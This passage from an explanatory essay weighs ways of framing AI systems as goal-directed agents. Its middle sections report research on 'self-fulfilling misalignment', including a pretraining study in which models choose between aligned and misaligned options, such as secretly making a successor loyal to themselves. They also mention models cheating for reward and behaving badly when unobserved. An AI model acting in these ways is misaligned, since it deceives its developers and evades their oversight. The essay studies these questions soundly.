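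Hallgren's illustrative survey of six fields that study agents, from control theory to behavioural economics, lists goal-directedness as necessary for prediction in all six. It lists memory as necessary in four, and theory of mind, the ability to model what others think, in only one. The fields' shared view of agents is therefore close to the broad definition of an agent as something that steers toward a goal. That definition doesn't specify how to find the goal or whom it should serve.

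### Does every system fail some frame?

With enough frames, almost any system will fail at least one. Suppose a sound system has a 5% chance of wrongly failing each frame, independent of its results on the others. It would then have a 23% chance of failing at least one of five frames, and a 64% chance of failing at least one of twenty. If a regulator required a pass under every frame, adding frames would eventually keep almost every system off the market.

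This is a good argument against requiring a system to pass under every frame, but frames are still useful to someone who asks how much harm each failure does and who bears it. In the example, the firms together lose 3 a week to overuse. Suppose the town loses 100 in a complete stoppage. Its average loss is then 0.05 × 100 = 5 a week with identical copies, compared with about 0.01 if the faults were independent. The shared fault is therefore the more urgent problem, even though it is rare and overuse happens every week.

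Some failures benefit other people. When three shops undercut one another, they miss the outcome that is best for the shopkeepers as a group, but their customers pay less. Anyone who judges that a system has failed should therefore say whom the failure harms. If they can't, or if no system could pass the test, there is little reason to act on the judgment.

The choice of frames can also be abused in the other direction. The owners of the water firms could publish the first three verdicts and leave out the last two. Choosing the frames and the conditions for failure before the evidence comes in would make this harder, as registering trials in advance does in medical research.

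### Can talk of goals create them?

A different objection is that describing AI systems as goal-seeking may help make them so, which conflicts with the claim that frames change nothing. Language models learn from text, including text about AI, so what people write about them may affect them in a way that writing about thermostats doesn't affect a thermostat.

Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, warned in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025) that a model that learns to predict essays about powerful AI systems with bad goals may become more likely to adopt such goals. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes him as calling the idea still "pretty hypothetical".

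Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran what they describe as the first controlled study of it. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, changing only what the training text contained about AI. In two versions, about 1% of the text consisted of synthetic documents (news reports, lectures, science fiction and so on) in which AI systems behaved badly or behaved well. The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one, a model designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The figures show how often the models chose the misaligned option:

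| Training text | Scenarios that the added documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI made a clear difference, which supports the objection. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Adding them raised the rate of misaligned choices by 6 points in scenarios like those in the documents, but not in others. Choosing at random would give a rate of 50%, so 51% is also hard to tell from having no preference. The good examples had by far the largest effect.

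Developers also train models further before releasing them. After that training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained with bad examples now also chose it less often than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that concentrated bad examples may make the behaviour easier for later training to target. They also report that other ways of adding the bad examples led to a lasting increase in misalignment.

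AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* accepts the mechanism but doubts that it is a major cause of what released models do. In an earlier experiment it discusses, researchers added the harmful documents by fine-tuning, which gives them more influence than they would have among billions of other pages. Even so, simple further training that addressed the model's behaviour greatly reduced its tendency to cheat for reward. This fits the newer study's main result for bad examples, but it fits less well with the lasting benefit of good ones, which suggests that further training does not erase everything a model has read about AI.

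It's unclear what this implies for talk of goals itself. Tice and colleagues varied whether the AI systems in the documents behaved well, but both sets of documents described systems that faced a choice and gave reasons for it. The best-behaved model was therefore trained on many descriptions of AI systems making deliberate choices. Testing the objection would require two sets of documents about the same good conduct, one explaining it by what the system wants and the other by the rules it follows.

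A description can also affect a model if the model comes to believe it. *What Happens When a Model Thinks It Is AGI?* points out that many safety concerns are conditional. For example, a model might behave badly only if it believed that nobody was overseeing it, and that condition is met if people deploy it without oversight. A prompt that tells a water model it is a ruthless competitor could be more harmful than the same description in an analyst's report.

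The evidence so far is a reason to be careful about such prompts and to publish examples of AI systems behaving well. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, using such examples reduced average performance on seven tests of capability by at most 4 percentage points. Refusing to describe goals at all would also cause a problem, since the regulator needs to know whether the water models are pursuing profit.

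### Scoring agency along dimensions

Some researchers avoid choosing a frame and instead measure how much of several properties a system has. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use four scales that run from 0 to 5:

- Autonomy is how far the system can act without direction or oversight.
- Efficacy is how much it can change its environment, and how consequential that environment is.
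- Goal complexity is how well it can break a goal into parts and balance them.
- Generality is how many kinds of task it can do.

They call the four scores an agentic profile, and give examples:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
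| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The two language models are long out of date, but the comparison still shows why a single score for agency would be misleading. The car has more autonomy than Claude but less generality, so which is "more of an agent" depends on how much weight someone gives each scale.

Chai and Railton also prefer a profile to a ranking. They list seven capacities: representing the environment, having goals, forming expectations about the value of possible actions, making decisions, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and doing all of this independently. A sponge larva that swims toward light and a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room both score low on this profile, but each still counts as an agent to some degree. A grain of sand in a current does not, even if it follows a similar path.

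The two schemes measure different things. Most of the capacities in Chai and Railton's scheme belong to the system itself, so moving it from a simulation to a real reservoir would not necessarily change them. The same move would raise its efficacy on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, because mistakes in the physical world are harder to undo. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that new tools, memory or a new deployment can change a system's profile even if the underlying model stays the same.

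A profile is useful even before anyone knows the system's goal. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that a system with restricted autonomy may need only periodic review, while a highly autonomous one may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. An inspector with 500 systems to check could use their profiles to decide which to check first.

For the water firms, though, profiles would miss most of what went wrong. An optimiser has a simple goal and a habit has none, so they should get different scores for goal complexity, but an inspector would need something like the charge to know which score to give. Each firm's profile would also be the same whether the total was 24 or 27, and whether the other firms ran the same model or different ones. A profile measures the complexity of a goal without identifying it, so a model that serves its owner and one that steals from her could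 have identical scores. An inspector could use profiles to decide how thoroughly to test a system and frames to decide which tests to run.

### Whether several frames predict better than one

None of the works consulted tests whether people who use several frames predict an AI system's failures better than people who use one. Hallgren's review of slime mould research is encouraging, but it draws on separate studies.

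A direct test would have two groups of reviewers examine the same 100 AI systems before release, with the same information and number of hours. One group would use whichever single frame its members thought best, and the other would divide its time among five. Each group would list the failures it expected, with a probability for each. A year later, the organisers could compare the lists with what had happened.

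The equal hours matter because any extra inspection might find more problems. The organisers would also have to count false alarms, since reviewers who use five frames have more chances to predict problems that never happen. They might well find that one frame is enough for a simple controller and that several are worth the effort for systems that interact. The example of the three water firms isn't evidence either way, because whoever invents an example also chooses the failures that each frame would reveal.
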